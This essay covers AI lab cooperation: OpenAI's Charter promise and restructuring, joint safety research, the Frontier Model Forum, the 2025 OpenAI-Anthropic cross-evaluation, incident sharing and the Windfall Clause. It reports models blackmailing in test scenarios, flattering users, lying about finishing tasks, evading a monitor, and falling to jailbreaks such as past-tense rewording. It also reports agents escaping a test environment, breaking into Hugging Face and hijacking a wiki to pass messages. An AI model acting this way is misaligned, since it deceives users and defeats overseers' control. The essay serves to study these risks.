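In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) defended its plans. It quoted the Charter's mission and the sentence about needing to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", which is a reason to raise more money and continue competing. It also said its founders had expected donations to provide the significant funding that AGI would require.

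The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is legally registered, oversee charities in their states. They secured 20 concessions before letting the restructuring go ahead on 28 October 2025, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). One requires the PBC to adopt the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called it "one of the key concessions that we got". The promise survived because the two attorneys general insisted on this requirement, which OpenAI had not offered in its original plan.

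#### Whether the promise is binding

80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the page for an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, describes the Charter, including the promise, as still binding. Not For Private Gain was more cautious, arguing that OpenAI had renewed its commitment but that the promise would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, the document that establishes the company. The certificate does not include the promise.

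These two views may be closer than they sound. Under their agreement with OpenAI, the attorneys general could take action if the PBC dropped the Charter altogether. It would be much harder for them to act if OpenAI kept the Charter but concluded every year that no rival qualified. The Charter leaves that judgement to OpenAI, so they would have to show that the conclusion was unreasonable or dishonest. A rival that expected help would have even less to rely on, since it is not a party to the agreement.

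The directors' duties could also depend on how they classify the decision. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests. On other matters, they may balance the two. Someone who wanted OpenAI to keep its promise could argue that doing so is a safety issue, because the promise appears in the Charter under long-term safety and is meant to leave time for precautions. But giving up a business then worth about $500 billion would also be an enormous commercial decision. OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

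The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested delays twice and met no pushback. The committee could carry out part of a decision to stop competing, by refusing one release after another. Its published powers don't include sending researchers or chips to a rival, so it could do little to assist one.

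The Foundation can also appoint and remove the PBC's directors, but nine of its own eleven directors now sit on both boards. The two who serve only the Foundation are Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for having a second Foundation-only director (*OpenAI Report Card*). A director on both boards who wanted to keep the promise would have to vote for it as a trustee of a charity and then defend it to investors as a director of a company.

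Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation received 26 per cent of the shares. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to support it. So outside investors could not easily vote out a board that kept the promise, as long as the Foundation supported that board.

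The Foundation has money at stake as well. Its shares were worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and close to $200 billion by September 2026. It will receive more if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this would make the Foundation favour speed where the public might need caution. Giving way to a rival would also cost the Foundation much of the money it plans to spend on its mission.

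One concession might help if OpenAI ever chose to merge with the leader. OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of any transaction that narrows the Foundation's rights, including a change of control, and they can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to examine it. Outsiders could therefore assess a merger that OpenAI had decided on, but they could not start one.

### New principles and an unanswered request

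OpenAI published a new set of principles in April 2026 that leaves out the promise. In June OpenAI (2026) presented "five core principles", beginning with "Democratization", as the guide to how it builds AI and takes part in public policy. On 24 June the Charter was still on its website with the promise in it, and OpenAI still introduced it as the principles it uses to carry out its mission. OpenAI therefore had two public sets of principles, and its agreement with the attorneys general covers the Charter.

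OpenAI did not withdraw the promise by leaving it out of a new list, since a commitment meant for one rare situation need not appear in every statement of values. But the list described what guides OpenAI's work, and it omitted the largest sacrifice the company had ever promised to make. According to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker investigation, people inside OpenAI have said that the Charter no longer guides the company's behaviour.

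In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control very powerful AI. The New Yorker reported in the same investigation that the team received about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware, before OpenAI dissolved it. Anyone with access to the accounts could have measured whether OpenAI kept this pledge, unlike its promise to assist a careful rival. If the report is right, the Charter's vague wording is only part of the problem, because OpenAI also missed a numerical target.

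Musk's lawsuit did not settle how far OpenAI's founding commitments still bind it. Down To Earth's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* reports that the jury took less than two hours to find that he had waited too long to sue. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding mission, and the trial produced no ruling on what the Charter requires, though it did produce useful evidence about Microsoft's rights.

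Another of the 20 concessions requires the PBC to publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, and that report may yet provide an answer. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in the first report that it remains committed to the promise and to describe how it has prepared to carry it out. Such preparations could be fairly modest, such as naming the people who would judge a rival's progress or checking which supplier contracts allow chips to be transferred.

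OpenAI's first report was due around the anniversary of its restructuring in late October. None seems to have appeared by the end of November, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has reported. Anthropic, also a PBC, has published one. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company under five headings, one of which is that AI safety should be "a universal practice backstopped by law", and closes with comments from the trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic chose the headings and assessed itself, but readers can at least compare its claims with its actions.

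### Has the trigger been met?

OpenAI does not appear to have said whether any rival has met the condition. An outsider judging whether a particular rival has met it needs a definition of AGI, a forecast of that rival's progress, and a view on whether the rival is careful enough.

How close a lab is to AGI depends heavily on the definition. The Charter's AGI outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", and much of that work is physical, such as nursing, building and cooking. A lab whose software excels at programming and mathematics might still be several years away if physical work counts, but could be very close if only work done at a computer does. Musk's definition in court, AI as smart as any human, leaves out economic value but requires AI to match the most capable people. The profit test from the Microsoft agreement would give odd results for a rival, which could pass it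 by selling a mediocre system to everyone or fail it by building AGI and giving it away.

The rivals' own forecasts differ. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. If OpenAI had accepted that forecast and treated powerful AI as AGI, it would have had to consider the two-year condition met, or nearly met, more than a year and a half ago. Hassabis said the same month that AGI was probably five to ten years away, which would put Google DeepMind well outside the two-year window.

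Both forecasts are old by the standards of the field. They also concern when such systems will exist, while the promise in the Charter depends on one project's chances of success. Estimating those chances from a forecast shows how much they depend on the number of labs. The invented example below assumes a 90 per cent chance that somebody builds AGI within two years.

| Lab | Chance of building AGI first, within two years | Chance of building it at all, within two years |
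|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 35% | 80% |
| First rival | 30% | 75% |
| Second rival | 15% | 60% |
| All others together | 10% | |

If "success" means building AGI first, neither rival comes near an even chance, even though AGI is almost certainly about to arrive. If it means building AGI at all, both rivals have a better than even chance, and so does OpenAI. With only one rival, the condition could still be met under the first reading, for example if a 90 per cent chance of AGI were split 55 to 35 in the rival's favour. Each additional strong lab lowers the others' chances of being first, so under this reading the promise may not take effect until one lab is far ahead or the race is nearly over.

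The growth of the field has weakened OpenAI's promise most clearly by making its condition harder to apply. The condition makes sense when one lab is obviously ahead, but in a close race among several labs, either none of them meets it or several do.

Someone who thinks the trigger has been met would use the second reading and name Anthropic. Its founders left OpenAI, its chief executive wrote most of the text that would apply, and its stated public purpose is much like OpenAI's. The same person could add that OpenAI now complains about the danger it described in 2018, a race without time for adequate precautions. On this view, it would be perverse to let ambiguous wording defeat the promise's purpose.

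However, the Charter's promise applies only if a rival comes close to building AGI "before we do", and OpenAI's statements suggest that it considers itself at least level with the leaders. In September 2026 it designated its Astra model as having critical capabilities in cyber operations, the highest level in its safety framework. A lab that announces this is unlikely to believe that a competitor is far ahead, although the designation does not measure progress toward AGI.

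OpenAI could also deny that any rival is careful enough. Agents running on its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The coalition Not For Private Gain notes that Anthropic's and Meta's models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though it considered OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. None of these labs meets a strict standard of care, but Anthropic probably meets a lenient one. OpenAI would be choosing the standard just after an embarrassing failure of its own, which may make it reluctant to declare a competitor safer.

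I think the condition, read literally, has probably not been met, mainly because of the words "before we do". But I put little weight on that conclusion, because a lab that stays near the front never has to keep this promise, and OpenAI has spent eight years and a great deal of outside funding staying there.

Even if OpenAI decided that Anthropic qualified for its help, the two companies would still have to work together. According to Tech Brew, Amodei wrote in his private notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". Altman still runs OpenAI, and Amodei might not want help that came with Altman's conditions.

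In 2018 OpenAI offered to accept a competitive disadvantage alone, but its more recent proposals call on other labs to take precautions too. On 30 November 2026 it published an essay, credited to Altman, Brockman and the company, calling for limits on how far AI may surpass people and for labs to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI wants these standards to be shared so that a cautious lab doesn't fall behind. As an example, OpenAI said that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety work, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

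One idea in the essay could make the old promise easier to apply. OpenAI proposes to measure capability mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and says it will publish its own progress. If its rivals did the same, outsiders could see who was ahead without relying on chief executives' forecasts, though they would still have to decide what score counts as close to AGI.

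## Joint safety research and testing of one another's models

Labs can also share safety research while competing over everything else. They might write a paper together about how AI systems go wrong, exchange lists of known attacks, or test one another's models. This requires less of labs than any other mechanism, because none has to give up any business or decide whether a rival is close to AGI, as under OpenAI's Charter.

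A lab seldom loses much by sharing a safety finding, because customers rarely pay for one on its own. Suppose a lab called Birch discovers that rewording a request in a simple way gets its chatbot to explain how to make a poison. Warning another lab, Alder, would take a few hours of staff time, and Birch would benefit too, because a poisoning that involved Alder's chatbot would also frighten Birch's customers.

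But sharing safety work doesn't stop labs from racing. If Alder needs six months to design and run the tests for a new model, and using Birch's tests would cut that to four, Alder can spend the two months it saves on more testing or release the model earlier. In the terms of the 2013 race model, shared research lets a lab be equally safe with less delay, but a lab that is afraid of losing can use the time saved to go faster.

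### Two joint papers, 2016 and 2017

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) appeared six months after OpenAI's launch. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. They surveyed about 170 earlier papers, according to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024). By an accident they meant a case where a designer has a task in mind but the system produces "harmful and unexpected results". They described five problems, using a cleaning robot as their example:

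- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: it covers a mess so that its camera no longer detects one.
- Oversight: people can't check every job, so it has to behave well with only occasional feedback.
- Safe exploration: it should not try out a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- Changed surroundings: habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

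The paper listed questions for researchers. It revealed nothing about any product and committed no lab to answering any of them, so the six contributors' employers gave up very little.

A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed the problem of oversight. Christiano and Amodei were by then at OpenAI, while Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind, which Legg had co-founded.

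In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn as high a score, or reward, as it can. Many video games come with a score, but it is hard to write one for scrambling an egg, and a program may earn plenty of points on a rough substitute without doing what its designers wanted. Christiano and colleagues had the program learn the score from people:

1. The program acts in its environment, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts it to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
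2. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal or impossible to compare.
3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns from these choices to give higher rewards to behaviour that people prefer.

All three steps run at the same time, so people keep correcting the predictor as the program finds new ways to behave. The predictor adds up the reward in each clip. If the totals are A and B, it estimates the chance that a person prefers the first clip as e^A / (e^A + e^B). With totals of 2 and 1, that chance is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the predictor until these estimates fit the choices people made. Chess ratings work much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

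On eight simulated robotics tasks, a program trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true score. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons for each game, the program learned a good deal in most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than a program trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which no score existed, with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

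The human work took between 30 minutes and five hours per task. At the American minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing. People had to judge less than 1 per cent of what the program did, but they had to do so throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

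"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", a June 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, thanks both labs for "supporting and encouraging this collaboration". Three months later, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that they feared an AGI dictatorship under DeepMind's chief executive. The labs' researchers could still work together because a joint paper did not require either lab to trust the other's leader with anything important.

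### How a safety technique became a product

A language model that has only learned to predict text will often continue a question with more questions. To make such models follow instructions, OpenAI adapted the method from the 2017 experiments, asking people to compare written answers instead of video clips. It applied the method to GPT-3 and announced the result, InstructGPT, in January 2022. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

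OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it that November. Anthropic and Google used versions of the method for their own chatbots. The method also spread as researchers moved between companies. Tom Brown, another contributor to the paper, joined Amodei in founding Anthropic, and Leike later worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" is the best-known joint safety research from OpenAI and DeepMind, the two leading labs of 2017. Its method counts as safety research because it gets a system to do what people want, which is also what customers pay for. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT, so the joint research helped start the commercial race that followed ChatGPT's release. This weakens the claim that labs can share safety research without feeding competition.

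Having two labs write the paper together may not have made much difference. Others had been training programs on human ratings for years, and OpenAI still had to do a lot of work to adapt the method to language. The method also has safety benefits, since labs use it to teach chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. Without it, labs would have had equally large models that were harder to control, though probably also fewer customers to compete for.

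Publishing also gave every lab the method at once, so neither OpenAI nor DeepMind could keep it to itself. In Gan's model, immediate and complete openness removes much of the reason to hurry. But OpenAI still gained a lead by being first to turn the method into a popular product. In the 2013 model, sharing can also make things worse if it narrows the gap between rivals. Warnings about a particular flaw and tests for dangerous behaviour are probably safer to share than training methods, because they do less to improve a product.

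### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in July 2023. Its membership is narrower than the Partnership on AI's because it admits only organisations that develop and deploy frontier models. Members must also show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to support the Forum's work, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic Launch Frontier Model Forum to Promote Safe AI*. Amazon and Meta joined later. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, listed these six companies as its members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June. The list includes neither xAI nor any Chinese lab.

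In October 2023 the four founders and several donors, including Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, committed more than $10 million to an AI Safety Fund for researchers outside the large companies, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). Microsoft invested about a thousand times as much in OpenAI the same year. The fund could still matter to a university group that needs a few hundred thousand dollars to build a test, but it cost the companies little.

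The Frontier Model Forum publishes mainly short issue briefs. In early 2025 it issued one on the danger thresholds in labs' safety policies and another on how to report tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Shared terms make what labs publish easier to compare, but the briefs don't oblige a member to run a test or to hold back a model that fails one.

The members went further in March 2025, when all of them signed an agreement on sharing information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* and Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* give three categories:

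- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) or ways to corrupt a model's training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including who may be behind them.
- Capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help with biological or nuclear weapons, to carry out cyberattacks or to act without human control.

Under this agreement, Birch could send Alder the wording of the poison prompt before anyone published it. Lawyers for the members helped define what the members could share, and sharing remains voluntary, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The limits make legal sense because exchanges about security flaws carry less risk under competition law than exchanges about research plans. The limits also let a member keep its most embarrassing findings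 to itself.

The Forum reports that members have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures, and that this has helped them improve their defences. Outsiders can't check how much it has helped. In *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a commenter on the discussion site GreaterWrong pointed out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders don't know whether anyone enforces it. The same commenter thought private channels could still be useful, because a company's lawyers and press officers may let rivals see research they wouldn't want the public to see.

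The best-documented use of the Forum has a strong commercial motive. In April 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was sharing information there about distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that Google and Anthropic were taking part, and that American officials estimated that unauthorised copying costs Silicon Valley's labs billions of dollars in profit a year. The companies also have a safety argument, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards. But the labs are cooperating against competitors outside their group, which is easier than sharing something that helps a rival inside it.

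### The exchange of tests in 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published their findings on the same day in August. Each lab used the other's API, the service outside developers use to access a model, and each relaxed some of the safety filters on its own models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

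In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on four OpenAI models and two Anthropic models. The OpenAI models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem before answering. The Anthropic models were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A version of Claude, acting as an auditor, did most of the testing. It invented situations, played the other people in them and talked to each model at length. A second copy of Claude then scored the conversations, usually without being able to tell which model it was judging.

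Anthropic's researchers found no model from Anthropic or OpenAI "egregiously misaligned", and OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better on most of their tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests, including advice on attacks and drug-making, and often a simple direct request was enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too easily. In the worst cases, a model at first urged a user with apparent delusions to seek help, then began to encourage the delusions a few exchanges later.

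In another test, Bowman and colleagues gave models a reason to blackmail someone in an invented company. o3 blackmailed the person in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent. The researchers had altered the scenario for these two models, so their figures can't be compared with the other models'. They also measured how well models could do a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. The Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's, though largely because they handled the test's software better.

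OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both matched o3's perfect score at keeping a password secret from users who tried to trick them into revealing it. They did slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks, and were most vulnerable to the very simple trick of putting a harmful question into the past tense. OpenAI's staff read many of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader.

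The models differed most clearly on factual questions they had to answer without looking anything up. The Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of these, so they seldom made false statements but often gave no help. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also more wrong ones. OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios, 100 times each, in which a model could gain by cheating or lying, for example by claiming to have finished an impossible programming job. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated or lied least often, and the two companies' models hardly differed overall.

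Both labs warned against treating the results as a ranking. Anthropic had built its software around Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with its tools in about 6 per cent of conversations. Anthropic could not see the OpenAI models' private reasoning and had to leave out o3-pro, a more powerful version of o3. OpenAI had designed many of its tests to expose weaknesses in its own models, which may have made other companies' models look better than they were. When Anthropic let a second AI auditor choose for itself how to probe the models, o3 no longer did better than the Claude models.

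The exchange was also limited as a check on racing because every model tested was already on sale. A bad result could influence the next model but couldn't delay a release, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the findings came out. Both labs said they had learned something, but OpenAI added that the weaknesses Anthropic found largely matched problems it was already working on, so the exchange may have mostly confirmed known problems. That confirmation is still useful because a competitor has little reason to be generous.

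Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon after the tests, following a dispute over terms of use. A company given access to test a rival's model for dangerous behaviour can also use that access to study a competing product.

It is unclear whether the two labs repeated the exchange in 2026. Bowman and colleagues expected such efforts to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and the testers don't know the other company's models well. The work also grows quickly with the number of labs. If each lab tests all the others, two labs need two rounds of testing and five need 20.

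Anthropic preferred to publish its test materials for anyone to use. This works with any number of labs, but a lab that runs a published test on its own models also judges the results. OpenAI pointed to the American and British government institutes that evaluate models. In September 2026, Anthropic took up the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the labs, where they could examine models before release.

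### Sharing news of accidents in 2026

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon reported that their own AI had also hacked other organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum. An early private warning from one of them could have led the others to check their test environments, but it is unclear whether any member gave one through the Forum.

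The agreement of March 2025 probably allowed a lab to warn the others when an agent broke out of a test, since this shows both a weakness in the lab's safeguards and a capability of concern. But most of the Forum's examples of weaknesses involve outsiders attacking a model, and in these incidents the model did the attacking. A lab also has reasons to delay a warning, such as legal liability, bad publicity and the risk of telling competitors what its unreleased systems can do.

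*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did, and may have told other labs privately in the meantime.

Two months before the Hugging Face disclosure, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer rules and protections to encourage companies to share information. It distinguished voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company must tell an authority within a set time after something goes wrong. Members can share information voluntarily through the Forum, but it is not an authority they must report to.

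On 4 August an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations, including the chip maker Nvidia, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, where companies could report accidents and near misses in confidence. The Linux Foundation, which backs the plan, said that no widely used system for this existed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Jacob Krell, a security specialist, told the magazine that near misses would be the most valuable reports, because a company has no reason to publish that an agent tested a boundary and failed to get past it.

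The leading labs were also planning a stronger body than the Forum. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they would call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and model it on FINRA, the industry body that regulates American stockbrokers. The American government supervises FINRA, but the labs intended to start their body by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

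The authority would write rules for reporting accidents, support outside testing before release, approve auditors and set out how labs should carry out their existing safety promises. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, Li Jia's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, adds that the planners had not settled whether the authority should test models itself. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be left out of the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to competitors, and one person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another body would solve the problem.

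In October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a small international trial of accident reporting. It would use common categories and borrow from aviation, where airlines and regulators study near misses as well as crashes. In November ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, joined six governments in the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies promised to give early warnings, allow some independent testing and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce the promises.

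## Common principles and promises to share profits

A lab may let a rival test its models and still want to win just as much. Some people therefore tried to change what labs wanted while nobody yet knew which lab would be ahead. A company that may well lose has more reason to agree to fair rules or shared profits than one that is about to win.

### The Asilomar principles

In early January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a conference for AI researchers, executives and scholars at Asilomar in California. It followed a similar meeting in Puerto Rico in 2015, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017).

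The organisers of the Asilomar meeting condensed opinions from published reports into a draft list of principles. Before the meeting, they surveyed the attendees and revised the list in response. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft, added principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then polled everyone on every version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

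With a threshold that high, just over a tenth of the room could block any sentence, which favours wording that costs nobody much. The fifth principle, headed "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It addresses the race between labs more directly than anything in the Partnership on AI's tenets. But it doesn't specify any standards, and a team could follow it without slowing down. (A separate principle on an "AI arms race" concerns autonomous weapons.)

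Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk both signed the Asilomar AI Principles, and research leaders at Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI endorsed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). Signing the same sentence about cooperation does not seem to have made Musk trust Hassabis, whom OpenAI's founders still feared in September 2017.

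The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) committed its signatories to nothing specific. It invites readers to sign to show support, and has 5,720 signatures. People signed as individuals, so Hassabis's signature did not bind Google. Signatories could also have reservations about what they had signed. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle against assuming upper limits on AI's future abilities, but said it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He was much more worried about job losses.

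A lab delaying a profitable release and giving the principles as its reason would be better evidence of influence. California's legislature unanimously endorsed the principles in August 2018, but the endorsement required nothing of the labs. In its Charter, published fifteen months after the conference, OpenAI made a promise that could require it to give up a great deal, but the document does not mention Asilomar.

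### A formula for sharing the winnings

The fifteenth Asilomar principle calls for AI's economic benefits to go to all of humanity but sets no amounts. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report for Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed amounts. OpenAI was among the report's funders.

Under a Windfall Clause, a company makes a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they exceed a set fraction of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. The threshold grows with the economy, because a profit that would be exceptional today might be ordinary in a much richer world. The share given away rises in bands, like income tax, and each rate applies only to the profits within its band.

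The table applies O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative rates to a company whose annual profits reach 2 per cent of world output, which is $2 trillion if world output is $100 trillion.

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | Company's profits in this band | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $100 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $900 billion | $9 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,000 billion | $200 billion |
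| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company owes $209 billion, or about 10 per cent of its profits, and keeps the remaining $1.79 trillion before tax. Earning more always leaves it with more, so it has no reason to hold its profits below a threshold.

O'Keefe and colleagues found no company that had ever earned enough to reach the 20 per cent band. When they wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 per cent of world output. The 1 per cent band is there partly for legal reasons, since a company that has already made small payments will find it harder to claim later that it never meant to be bound.

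### Why signing early should be cheap

O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, when they assumed the world economy would be worth $268 trillion. If it did, the company would owe about $488 billion a year. After accounting for the 1 per cent chance and discounting the payments at 10 per cent a year, the report put the expected cost of signing in 2019 at $649 million in 2010 dollars.

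The calculation discounts payments by multiplying them by 0.9 for each year of delay. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion. A large technology company could manage either sum. Gilead Sciences, a drug maker and the biggest corporate donor of 2015, gave away about $447 million in cash that year, whereas the estimate for the clause covers all future payments.

The low cost depends on signing early. If the company had an even chance of making the same payments starting ten years from now, the expected cost would be about $1 trillion. A lab that can see AGI coming therefore has a strong reason not to sign, so the labs most likely to earn a windfall may be the hardest to recruit. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that "the clock is ticking" and pointed out that a company's willingness to sign suggests it does not expect a windfall soon.

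A company might sign anyway because the benefits would come long before the payments. Researchers who care about the social effects of their work might be easier to hire, and governments might be less inclined to seize or heavily tax a company that had promised to share. O'Keefe and colleagues found a precedent in the Belgian Congo. The mining company Union Minière made so much money from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that it feared nationalisation, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

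### What sharing would do to the race

The report was mainly about inequality and lost jobs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added the clause to the 2013 race model to see whether it would also make labs more careful.

In that model's example, where each team considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, team A cuts its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead of team B, which creates a 70 per cent risk of disaster. Suppose both teams have promised half the prize to good causes, and each values a dollar given to them at 80 cents. If A wins safely, B gets nothing from the half A keeps, but values the donated half at 0.4 of the whole prize. B then has less reason to gamble, so A can raise its safety level to 0.54, and the risk falls to 46 per cent.

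If they promise about three-quarters of the prize, A can take full precautions. Its expected payoff rises from 0.3 to about 0.85, even though it gives away most of its winnings, because it no longer faces a 70 per cent chance of ending up with nothing.

In this model, the clause reduces risk-taking only if the losing team cares about the causes that receive the donated money. Otherwise B still gets nothing when A wins, and because half a prize is better than nothing, B gambles exactly as before. A real company with a profitable business might also become more cautious if the prize shrank, since it would be risking that business for less, but the teams in the model have nothing else to lose.

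More competitors make the clause more attractive. Suppose enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Bova and colleagues' formulas imply that two companies that don't yet know who is ahead would both gain by promising the entire prize if each values a donated dollar at more than about 17 cents. With five companies, the threshold is about 3 cents, because their prospects without the clause are so poor.

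Bova and colleagues proposed that the profit-sharing clause take effect only when all competitors have signed, so that no company gives up profits while a rival keeps its own. However, any one company can then block the arrangement by refusing, and a refusal becomes more likely as the field grows. Competition law complicates the proposal further, since Hua and Belfield considered such promises safest when each company signs separately with a trust.

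Bova and colleagues also asked whether companies would want to withdraw from the clause once they learned who was ahead. Companies would usually stay, because the race would be more dangerous without the clause. But a leader so far ahead that it would take full precautions anyway would only lose money by staying. Once a company has won, the clause no longer protects it, and every payment is a loss. Bova and colleagues said the largest concern about the clause's credibility was doubt about whether companies would honour their commitments.

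### Objections to the clause

A company could try to avoid paying by moving its profits to a subsidiary that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed having the parent company sign for the whole group and calculate what it owes from the group's combined profits. Paying the money out to shareholders first would break the law, because a company can pay dividends only from what remains after its debts. Selling the AI to a company that hadn't signed would not help much, since the sale price would count as profit. O'Keefe and colleagues expected companies to find other loopholes, but their answers to these ones are fairly convincing because tax authorities and accountants already deal with similar tricks.

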